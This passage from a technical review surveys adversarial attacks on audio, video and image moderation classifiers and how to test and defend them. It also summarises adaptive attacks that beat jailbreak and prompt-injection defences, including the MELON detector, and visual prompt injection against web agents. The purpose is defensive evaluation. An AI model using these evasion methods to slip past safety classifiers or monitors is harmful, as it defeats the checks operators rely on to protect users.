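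Attacks are harder still when the audio is played in a real room. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) played altered recordings to Kaldi through a loudspeaker. At most 5 of 20 ever produced the exact target sentence, and at most 2 of 20 did with masking. They rightly point out that an attacker needs only one recording that works and can choose it in advance, but these success rates are far below 100%.

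| Study | Recogniser | Fed directly | Simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2018 | Kaldi | Up to 98% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | Lingvo | 100% | 50% to 65% with averaging | Not tested |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2020 | Kaldi | Not the aim | Used to make the attack | At most 5 of 20 |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, 2023 | SpeechBrain | 95.5% with masking | 86% for one short phrase | 0%, or 8.4% after matching the room's echo time |

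Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out something important, possibly the distortion that loudspeakers and microphones add. Their attack worked better when they matched the simulated rooms to the real one, but in *IMPERIO*, tailoring the attack to the room made the attack worse. With so few recordings and rooms, it is hard to tell which finding is right.

Room acoustics affect an attack on a content classifier only if the sound travels through a room. Someone who uploads an audio file is in much the same position as the researchers of 2018 and 2019, so the attacks' poor results in real rooms give little reassurance to a service that accepts uploads.

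### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Many newer speech systems start from a large encoder trained on unlabelled speech, with a small classifier on top. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, tested three such encoders under white-box attack at 30 dB. A recording counted as correct only if the classifier judged it correctly under all four attacks in the test. The results for Wav2Vec2 Large were:

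| Task | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Attacked, after the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a spoken keyword | 95.2% | 5.5% | 67.4% |
| Recognising what the speaker wants | 94.1% | 2.7% | 66.7% |
| Identifying the speaker | 87.6% | 0.5% | 37.7% |
| Recognising emotion | 67.5% | 0.8% | 29.6% |

None of the undefended classifiers scored above 7.5% under attack with any of the three encoders. A change with a thousandth of the recording's energy was enough. These are research tasks, not content moderation, but SoundGuard, the part of AudioGuard that detects public figures' and children's voices, has the same broad design. The speaker-identification row is probably the closest available guide to how SoundGuard would do under attack, and it suggests SoundGuard would do badly. AudioGuard did score 95.3% on AdvWave, a collection of adversarial recordings that Kang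 and colleagues included in their tests, but the collection already existed, so nobody had made its recordings to fool AudioGuard.

Of the four attacks, the one that used masking was the weakest against the defended version of Wav2Vec2 on every task. This suggests that making an attack inaudible lowers its success rate.

The speech results also bear on a question left open for images, whether an attack made on a public model still works on a company's private, fine-tuned copy. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public speech recognisers for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then attacked the fine-tuned versions without querying them, using untargeted changes made with only the public originals and limited to 27 dB. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the problem, although the researchers' own defence lowered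 the error rate to 27.8%. An operator who fine-tunes a public recogniser to produce transcripts for moderation should not rely on keeping the weights secret for protection. The two studies share three authors, so confirmation from another group would be useful.

The older finding about targeted attacks has also held up, at least for files fed directly into the recogniser. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), such attacks still succeeded almost every time on the recognisers tested, but they weakened when the model ran at a different numerical precision from the one used to make the attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that older attack methods lose most of their effect on Whisper models trained to resist attack, while a newer kind keeps much of its effect.

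Evidence on audio-language models is thinner. According to *AnchorPrompt* (2026), benchmarks for these models rely mostly on clean recordings. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports that limited changes to harmless speech could make open models produce harmful answers while listeners heard only the harmless speech. In *SARSteer* (2025), the attack success rate for harmful spoken requests to Qwen2-Audio was 24.4% with calculated changes and 27.2% with random noise. The noise was at least twice as strong, so the comparison isn't fair, but readers who saw only the first figure would have credited the calculation with an effect that random noise can also produce.

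Ordinary processing can also greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector of synthetic speech that averaged 74% accuracy across a range of alterations. Audio compression and changes of pitch or speed were among the most challenging, while added noise and inserted silence had much less effect. A test that allows only small additions to the waveform would leave out most of the hard cases.

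### How a wrong transcript defeats a text classifier

Transcript-based moderation scores only the recogniser's words, so an attacker can defeat it without fooling the text classifier. For example, an attacker could make the recogniser transcribe a spoken threat as a remark about the weather. The text classifier would correctly label the remark harmless and the threat would pass, so improving the classifier would not help. The same method can cause a false alarm if the recogniser transcribes a threat that nobody spoke. An attacker may not need to produce a particular sentence, because a text classifier cannot flag words that are missing from the transcript. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that suppress part of Whisper's transcript.

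Ordinary transcription errors do much less harm. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the typical word error rate on noisy speech at 8% to 12%. If a violation depends on a single word and errors fall at random, a 10% error rate leaves that word intact nine times in ten, but an attacker would target that word. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), replacing the recogniser's transcripts with corrected ones improved the text classifiers only slightly, which is consistent with ordinary errors doing less harm. Kang and colleagues' method of training the text classifier on realistic transcription errors probably helps with garbled words too, but it can't help when the transcript is fluent and wrong.

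The attacker gains very little if the answering model reads the same wrong transcript as the classifier, because the model then just answers the remark about the weather. But if the model processes the audio directly, or if the recording goes to other people, the threat arrives intact while the classifier checks only the wrong transcript. None of the studies above measured how many violations a complete moderation system misses under such an attack, so the 92.6% word error rate cannot be converted into a loss of recall.

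### What a perturbation must survive in a video

A video perturbation must survive several processing steps to affect the classifier's verdict. Lossy compression removes some fine detail and stores many frames mainly as differences from neighbouring frames, which tends to damage faint noise that varies from frame to frame. The classifier's software then samples a few frames, and many video models merge or discard tokens to reduce computation.

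Frame sampling makes it harder to evade a video classifier than to trigger a false alarm. Suppose a service samples 30 frames from a video, all of which violate its policy, and blocks the video if any one is flagged. If an attack has a 90% chance of working on each frame and the results are independent, the chance that all 30 frames pass is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The real figure would be higher because neighbouring frames are alike. Someone trying to get a harmless video blocked needs to succeed on only one frame.

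*VidDoS* (2026) found that changes spread thinly over separate frames had a negligible effect on video-language models, apparently because the models combine information across frames and filter out the changes. A change concentrated in one patch of the picture survived. The attack, which was designed to waste computation, lengthened one model's answers from about 31 tokens to 463. On a guard model that writes explanations, it might cause delays without changing the verdict.

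*Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) tested whether changes meant to stop video models from describing people's videos still work after processing. They did after the researchers smoothed the videos or halved their width and height, but the researchers had designed the changes with both operations in mind. The changes also survived conversion to the FFV1 format, but FFV1 is lossless, so this is weak evidence that they would survive the compression most video sites use.

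Another kind of attack targets the choice of frames. Some systems score each frame for relevance to the user's question and keep the best ones. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system that could keep 32 frames from a pool of about 136, four of which came from a harmful clip. Without any perturbation, the system kept an average of 1.69 of the four, compared with 0.94 for random choice. One perturbation removed about a third of the harmful frames it would otherwise have kept, which eliminated most of its advantage over random choice. When the system took frames at regular intervals instead, none of the six perturbations tested changed the model's output.

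Sampling frames at regular intervals can still miss short clips. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) calls this omission and distinguishes it from suppression, in which the software samples harmful frames but loses the harmful content when it compresses them into tokens. According to *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), suppression can make the model miss material that is plainly visible to a viewer, and sampling more frames does not help.

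## How can a test show that a classifier withstands attack?

The attack success rates in the studies described so far range from zero to 100%, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers allowed the attacker to do. A claim that a classifier "stops 98% of attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. Even a well-described test shows at most that a certain kind of attacker, making a certain amount of effort, did not get past the classifier, which doesn't prove that the classifier is secure.

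### What a test has to state

A useful test report gives the attacker's goal and access, the perturbation budget, the number of attempts, and who judges success. For an image classifier, it might say:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make a violent image pass as permitted at a threshold of 0.8 |
| Access | The attacker knows the classifier's design and receives a score for each upload, but doesn't have the weights |
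| Perturbation budget | No pixel value changes by more than 8/255 |
| Attempts | Up to 1,000 practice uploads per image, then one final upload |
| Judge of success | The score is below 0.8, and at least two of three reviewers still label the image violent |

A test's goal should include the threshold at which the classifier flags content, because lowering it makes evasion harder and false-alarm attacks easier. The test report should also give the false positive rate at that threshold, because a classifier can prevent all evasion by flagging everything.

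Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who have the model's weights, those who receive only its scores, and those who see only its final output. An attacker without the weights may still know how the defence works, for example that the operator blurs every image before scoring it. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know the design, because a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked password.

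A limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, makes a test easy to repeat, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. They could crop the picture, add a border or photograph it on a screen. To cover those attacks, a tester needs a different rule, such as allowing any edit as long as reviewers still judge the image violent.

A test needs separate limits for practice attempts and final uploads. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the classifier can practise millions of times without the operator noticing, while one who has to practise on the live service may lose their account after a few flagged attempts.

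An attacker can get almost any image past a classifier by blurring it until nothing is recognisable, but this isn't evasion because the image no longer breaks the policy. So while software can check the classifier's score, a separate judge, human or automated, has to check the content. Automated judges are quick, but Nasr and colleagues warn that they are classifiers too, so an attack may fool the judge instead of the defence. The researchers checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

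Testers also count successes in different ways. Suppose a classifier flags 950 of 1,000 violating images, and an attack then gets 380 of those 950 past it. The attack success rate is 40% if the tester counts only the 950 images originally caught, and 43% if the tester includes all 1,000 and counts the 50 original misses as successes. Recall under attack is 57%, because the classifier still flags 570 of the 1,000. All three figures correctly describe the same result, so a 40% success rate in one report and 43% in another do not necessarily mean that the classifiers performed differently.

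### Why old attacks give flattering results

The easiest test is to run the classifier on attacks that other researchers have already published, but the results can be very misleading. In the false-alarm study by Shi and colleagues, altered pictures usually fooled the guard model they were made for but hardly ever fooled another one. A tester who used only pictures made for other models would have concluded that a vulnerable model was nearly immune.

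A developer may also have trained the classifier on the published attacks, perhaps without realising it, so a good score could partly reflect memorisation. Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. A fixed collection of attacks cannot switch methods when one fails, as a real attacker would.

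Failing a simple test is more informative than passing one. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 guard models on text prompts at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some tests made simple changes to a harmful prompt, using typos, disguised keywords, ciphers or veiled expressions. Others used role-play and other methods designed to bypass a language model's own safety training, or added tokens chosen to cause errors.

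Simple changes were enough to evade most of the 15 guard models. Bassani and Sanchez found that a single adversarial token deceived the models 44.5% of the time on average. Some models may have done much better than that, and the result is not direct evidence about images. But it matters for multimodal systems that screen speech by running a text classifier on the transcript, or that check the written prompt before generating a picture.

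Old attacks still have a use in comparing two versions of a classifier, because both versions face the same items.

### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, the attacker finds out how the defence works, tries an attack, looks at the result and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way. All 12 protect language models, and none is an image, audio or video classifier. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user.

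The researchers had several ways of searching for an attack:

- A gradient method used the model's weights to work out which words to change.
- A reinforcement learning method had a language model suggest attacks, then trained it to produce more like the ones that scored well.
- A search method kept the best attempts and had a language model write variations on them.
- An online competition let more than 500 people try for themselves.

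Researchers attacked 12 defences, choosing for each the method that seemed most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates close to zero. Two defences that change the model's prompt had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but a search method beat both more than 95% of the time.

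Four of the defences most resemble content classifiers because they are separate detectors that label text as safe or unsafe. The search method received each detector's confidence score along with its label. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the fourth. Withholding exact scores would probably have slowed the search, but the people in the competition also beat the detectors, often with less feedback.

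In the study, keeping the details of a defence called MELON secret gave it only a little protection against a persistent attacker. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a different task, and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search method beat it 76% of the time without being told how it worked. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had a full description and could write instructions that applied only in the first run.

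On a subset of the tests, the search method succeeded in 69% of cases and the human competitors in all of them. The human figure combines the efforts of everyone who took part, so it does not show that a typical person is better than the program. Nasr and colleagues also say that simple gradient methods have been far more effective than people at attacking image classifiers. A tester of an image classifier should therefore start with gradient methods. Using both gradient methods and people seems sensible for a guard model that reads a written request along with the picture.

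The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how difficult that was. An operator needs to know both, because a classifier that can be beaten only after days of computing may still stop most attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Fixed and adaptive tests side by side

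Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, ran both kinds of test on the same defences for web agents, which are AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. Each test page showed a pop-up with an ordinary message, such as "Your session has expired", and a button that led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in page or a fake permission page. The attacks used wording and layout, and the rules excluded tiny pixel changes. The study is about protecting agents, not enforcing a content policy, but its design would suit a content classifier well.

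The fixed attack used the same set of pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model received a description of the defence and its feedback, then rewrote the pop-up and chose a new background. It had at most ten tries per page and no access to the defence's weights. The researchers ran the chosen page three more times and counted only those runs, so that one lucky success could not inflate the result. They judged success from web addresses, the agent's actions and server logs rather than using another model as a judge.

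The results for agents that receive only screenshots were:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B, a detector | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each proposed action | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds examples to the agent's prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all ten defences tested | 78.2% | 91.9% |

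With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 92.0% of the time. SnapGuard was the best defence in the fixed test by a wide margin, but it had hardly recognised the attacks. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which happened to react to the plain pages used in the test. Most of the protection disappeared against the adaptive attacker, probably because that attacker could change the background.

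Most of the other defences did nothing against even the fixed attack, although several had cut the success of an older set of pop-ups, which openly stated the malicious task, to nearly zero. Switching to new attacks that looked harmless removed most of the protection these defences had offered. Adapting the attacks to each defence made little further difference, because hardly any protection was left.

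Some of the increase in the table may have nothing to do with evading the defence. One detector raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so the agent behaved as if it had no defence, but the adaptive attack still raised the success rate from 92.0% to 96.9%. Evading the detector can't explain that gain, so the new pages were probably just better at fooling the agent. Running the adaptive attack on an undefended agent as well would have shown how much of the increase in each row to expect without any evasion.

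Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the baseline they give for comparison comes from the fixed test. Apparently nobody ran a new adaptive search against the retrained detector, so the zero shows only that it had learned to recognise pages like those in its training data. It also became more likely to flag pop-ups in general. Its false positive rate on legitimate ones rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that use only screenshots, and to 76.7% for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

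### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result comes from setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

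A 1% success rate sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt. A tester could truthfully report either "2% of attempts succeed" or "87% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts", which is another reason to state the number of attempts.

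Putting the two calculations together shows how large a clean test has to be:

| Attempts in the test, none successful | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Ten altered copies of each of 30 images make 300 attempts, but if one copy fails, the other nine may well fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent attempts and the upper bound is 9.5%. The web agent study's 540 runs per defence may not be independent either, because they were three repeats of 180 pages built from six pop-ups and ten websites.

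The calculations also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. As an invented example, suppose the chance starts at 0.1% and doubles after every ten attempts. After 80 attempts, this attacker has a 93% chance of having succeeded at least once. If the chance per attempt had stayed at 0.1%, that figure would be about 8%.

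A larger sample doesn't fix this problem. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, random noise barely moved the score, while a calculated change of the same size reversed the classification. A tester could try random noise 30,000 times instead of 300 and still never succeed. The upper bound would be correct for random noise, but an attacker with the weights would succeed on the first attempt.

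For an adaptive attack, plotting the attack success rate against the number of attempts is more useful. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, the tester stopped too early, and the final rate is best read as a minimum.

### Testing with images that are illegal to hold

Measuring a classifier's recall requires violating images, and testing whether it can be evaded requires altered copies of them. For child sexual abuse imagery, a company normally can't lawfully have either. In the UK, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains, a 1978 law covers taking, distributing and showing such images, and a 1988 law covers possessing them. The 1978 law also applies to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, regardless of how they were made. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by producing the test set with an image generator. The UK government's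 *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images is already illegal.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes creating or possessing this material as illegal "in all contexts", although the law has some defences, including for the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom. AISI says that most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says more precisely that the law either blocks companies from testing or exposes them to significant legal risk. As a result, it says, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked.

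A developer can still test the classifier indirectly. It can ask an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images to run the classifier and return only the figures, or it can attack a classifier of the same design on a lawful category, such as adult nudity. The second test would show whether the design is easy to fool, but not how well the real classifier recognises abuse. The developer can test false-alarm attacks directly, because these start from harmless photographs that remain harmless after the change. Evasion attacks matter more for this category but are harder to test.

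The UK has begun to create an exception for authorised testers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to a 2026 briefing that the law firm DWF wrote for police forces. Section 111, in force since 29 June, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give these testers a defence to offences involving indecent images of children and extreme pornography, and to some offences involving intimate images of adults. The defence could also cover a new offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to generate abuse images, though the Act's published text still marks that offence as not yet in force.

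Under section 111, a tester has a defence only once regulations provide one and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. The regulations can set conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. When the government proposed the power, it said that Parliament would have to approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as possible testers. AISI expects only a few authorisations, under strict conditions that it will help to design.

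It is unclear how much the new defence will help people who test classifiers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines the permitted activity as testing whether a technology was made, or could be used, to create prohibited material. Testing an image generator clearly fits this definition. Testing a generator together with its output filter might also fit, because the aim is still to find out whether the system can output abuse images. A classifier that only screens users' uploads creates nothing, so testing it seems to fall outside the definition unless the test is part of testing something else. The operator of such a classifier would need legal advice before relying on the defence.

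### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to calculate it, in the instructions for use. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and attacks on the training data. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate, a perturbation budget or a number of attempts.

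These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Content moderation is not on the high-risk list, so Article 15 probably won't apply to an ordinary chatbot's image filter. It could still matter when a classifier is part of a high-risk system.

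Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary guidance. It gives testers a common vocabulary for describing an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which covers much of what a test report needs to state. It also recommends evaluating defences against strong adaptive attacks. It does not specify how many attempts are enough or what success rate is acceptable, so an operator who follows both documents still has to choose those numbers and justify them.

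## Which defences reduce the effect of adversarial examples, and at what cost?

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images, has worked best against strong attacks, but it needs far more computing power and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, though only for changes much smaller than those in the attacks described so far. Cleaning the input or comparing two models' answers is simpler to add, but an attacker who knows about either defence can often get around it. An operator can also make attacks harder without changing the classifier, for example by limiting how often someone can try.

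### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst altered version of each image:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the earlier attack formulas. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which projected gradient descent, described earlier, solves approximately, and the minimum outside is the developer's. In each round, the software alters a batch of images to fool the classifier with its current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier gets those images right. The next round needs new alterations because the weights have changed.

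The repeated search for alterations takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training the paper's best model also used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the model only had to sort pictures 32 pixels wide, from the research collection CIFAR-10, into ten classes such as horses and ships.

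Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The last column below comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same architecture:

| Test | Budget | Best accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Average accuracy lost on unaltered images |
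|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | 85.0% | 95.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 59.7% | 78.6% | 8.5 points |

Adversarial training clearly works, since an ordinary network scores 94.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and zero under attack. But models trained this way still fail on about a quarter of the images in the easiest of the three collections under the 8/255 budget. Bunzel reports 75.3% under attack for one CIFAR-10 model, while RobustBench's own table lists 73.1% for the same model, so gaps of a point or two between the leading models mean little.

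The average losses include many older models, and recent ones lose less accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network in the same table, although it is larger and was trained on far more data. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 69.7% under attack, but it requires running both networks.

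Defences against adversarial examples have improved slowly. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. It also found that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. The newest models in RobustBench date from 2024.

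Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Part of that limit comes from the test itself. In a small study with human viewers, they estimated that about 10% of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original labels, so a classifier marked wrong on those pictures may have been right. The same could happen when testing a content classifier, which is another reason to have people confirm that an altered image still violates the policy.

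A classifier may also remain weak against changes that were not in its training. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helped on average across many kinds of distortion. Still, an operator whose users upload hazy or badly lit photographs would want to test for this weakness. Training against pixel changes of up to 8/255 also does not guarantee robustness to cropping or other edits outside that limit.

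### Few tests on safety classifiers

Few published studies apply adversarial training to classifiers that enforce a content policy. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, where they used an adversarially trained model to detect pornography. They trained CLIP's image encoder so that its vector for an altered photograph would stay close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered photograph. This training needs no labels, and because the vectors stay similar, a developer can replace the original encoder with the new one in an existing system.

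To classify an image, the software compared it with 1,500 labelled reference pictures, divided equally between pornographic, neutral and "sexy", and gave it the label of the most similar one. The attacker knew the encoder but not the reference pictures, and could change each value by up to 8/255. The researchers calculated new alterations for each encoder, so the attack took account of the defence:

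| Encoder | Pornographic images recognised, unaltered | Same, under evasion | Neutral images recognised, unaltered | Same, under false-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

Resistance to evasion increased greatly, and accuracy on unaltered images barely fell. False-alarm attacks remained a serious problem, causing about half the neutral images to be misclassified.

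Although accuracy was similar, adversarial training raised the share of unaltered neutral images labelled pornographic from 4.0% to 7.2%, while fewer were labelled "sexy". For the 999,000 permitted images in the earlier example, that would mean about 71,900 wrong flags instead of 40,000. Neither classifier is accurate enough for automatic blocking at that base rate.

Croce and colleagues also attacked NSFW_Detector, the CLIP-based classifier that LAION used on its image collections. Its recall fell from 99.6% to 28.2% when the attacker knew only the encoder, and to zero when the attacker knew the whole classifier. Combining NSFW_Detector with the adversarially trained encoder raised recall under attack to 91.0%. But when the attack aimed to cause false alarms, only 9.3% of safe images still passed, compared with 56.4% for the adversarially trained encoder alone. These figures fit a rule that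 flags an image if either classifier does, since an attacker must then fool both to evade detection but only one to cause a false alarm.

Qu and colleagues altered images that seven open-source safety classifiers had judged correctly. NudeNet had the lowest accuracy on the altered images, about 29%, while classifiers built on large pretrained models did better. But CLIP's pretraining can give little protection against a stronger attack, as ordinary CLIP scored only 4.2% in the table.

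The word "adversarial" can also be misleading in descriptions of training data. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) describes a training set of more than a million image-text pairs, some of them perturbed. Training on a fixed set of perturbed images is a weaker defence than adversarial training, which recalculates the perturbations as the model's weights change. *ShieldGemma 2* also calls its generated training images adversarial, but the term there apparently refers to difficult examples, not pixel changes within a stated budget.

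### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common verdict. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning verdict, and p is more than half, then no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

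Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The guarantee holds because a small change to the original shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. That is a Euclidean size, measured on image values from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 has a Euclidean size of about 12.2, roughly 21 times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the standard attack, and it covers surprisingly little else:

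| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Euclidean size | Covered by a radius of 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value | 12.2 | No |
| 1/255 on every value | 1.5 | No |
| One black pixel turned white | 1.7 | No |
| 8/255 on 300 of the 150,528 values | 0.54 | Yes |

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's verdict will stay the same under every attack inside the radius, including an adaptive one, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how hard a tester tried. It doesn't cover attacks outside the radius, though these might still fail. It also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct, so a violating image that the classifier passes can have a certificate too.

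More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the picture. Even with p = 0.9999, covering a change of size 12.2 would require a σ of about 3.3. That is more than three times the difference between black and white, so almost nothing of the original image would remain.

The method is also slow, because the operator has to estimate p by classifying noisy copies. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the operator needs 688 copies that all get the same verdict. At SafeVision's 0.065 seconds per image, classifying them one after another would take about 45 seconds. That might be acceptable for checking a few high-risk images, but not for screening every upload.

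### Compressing, blurring or regenerating the image

JPEG compression and smoothing stopped only a minority of the false-alarm attacks in the KDD 2026 study, even though the attacker had not planned for either. Many services already compress or resize uploads, but this result suggests that such processing won't reliably remove adversarial changes.

An attacker who expects blurring can choose changes that survive it. If four neighbouring pixels change by +8, −8, −8 and +8 brightness steps, the changes average to zero and the blur removes them. If the attacker adds 8 to all four instead, the average is still 8. In practice, the attacker finds such changes by including the blur in the gradient calculation. JPEG compression is slightly harder to include because it rounds numbers, which gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation.

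Diffusion-based cleaning uses an image generator trained to remove noise. The software adds random noise to mask the attacker's changes, and the generator then reconstructs a clean picture. The attack can survive if the software adds too little noise, but adding too much may cause the generator to lose or invent details, such as a small weapon or the symbol in a tattoo. Reconstruction usually takes many steps, which adds processing time for each image.

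Diffusion cleaning is also difficult to test. An adaptive attacker has to calculate gradients through the whole reconstruction and average them over many random runs, and doing this badly makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences from RobustBench if they use randomness, have gradients of zero or run an optimisation loop, because these features often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Diffusion cleaning normally uses randomness, so RobustBench has no comparable figure for it. An early version of the leaderboard, from about 2020, supports this caution. Four published defences scored below 2% under AutoAttack, although all were at least 89% accurate on unaltered images.

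### Detecting attacks through disagreement

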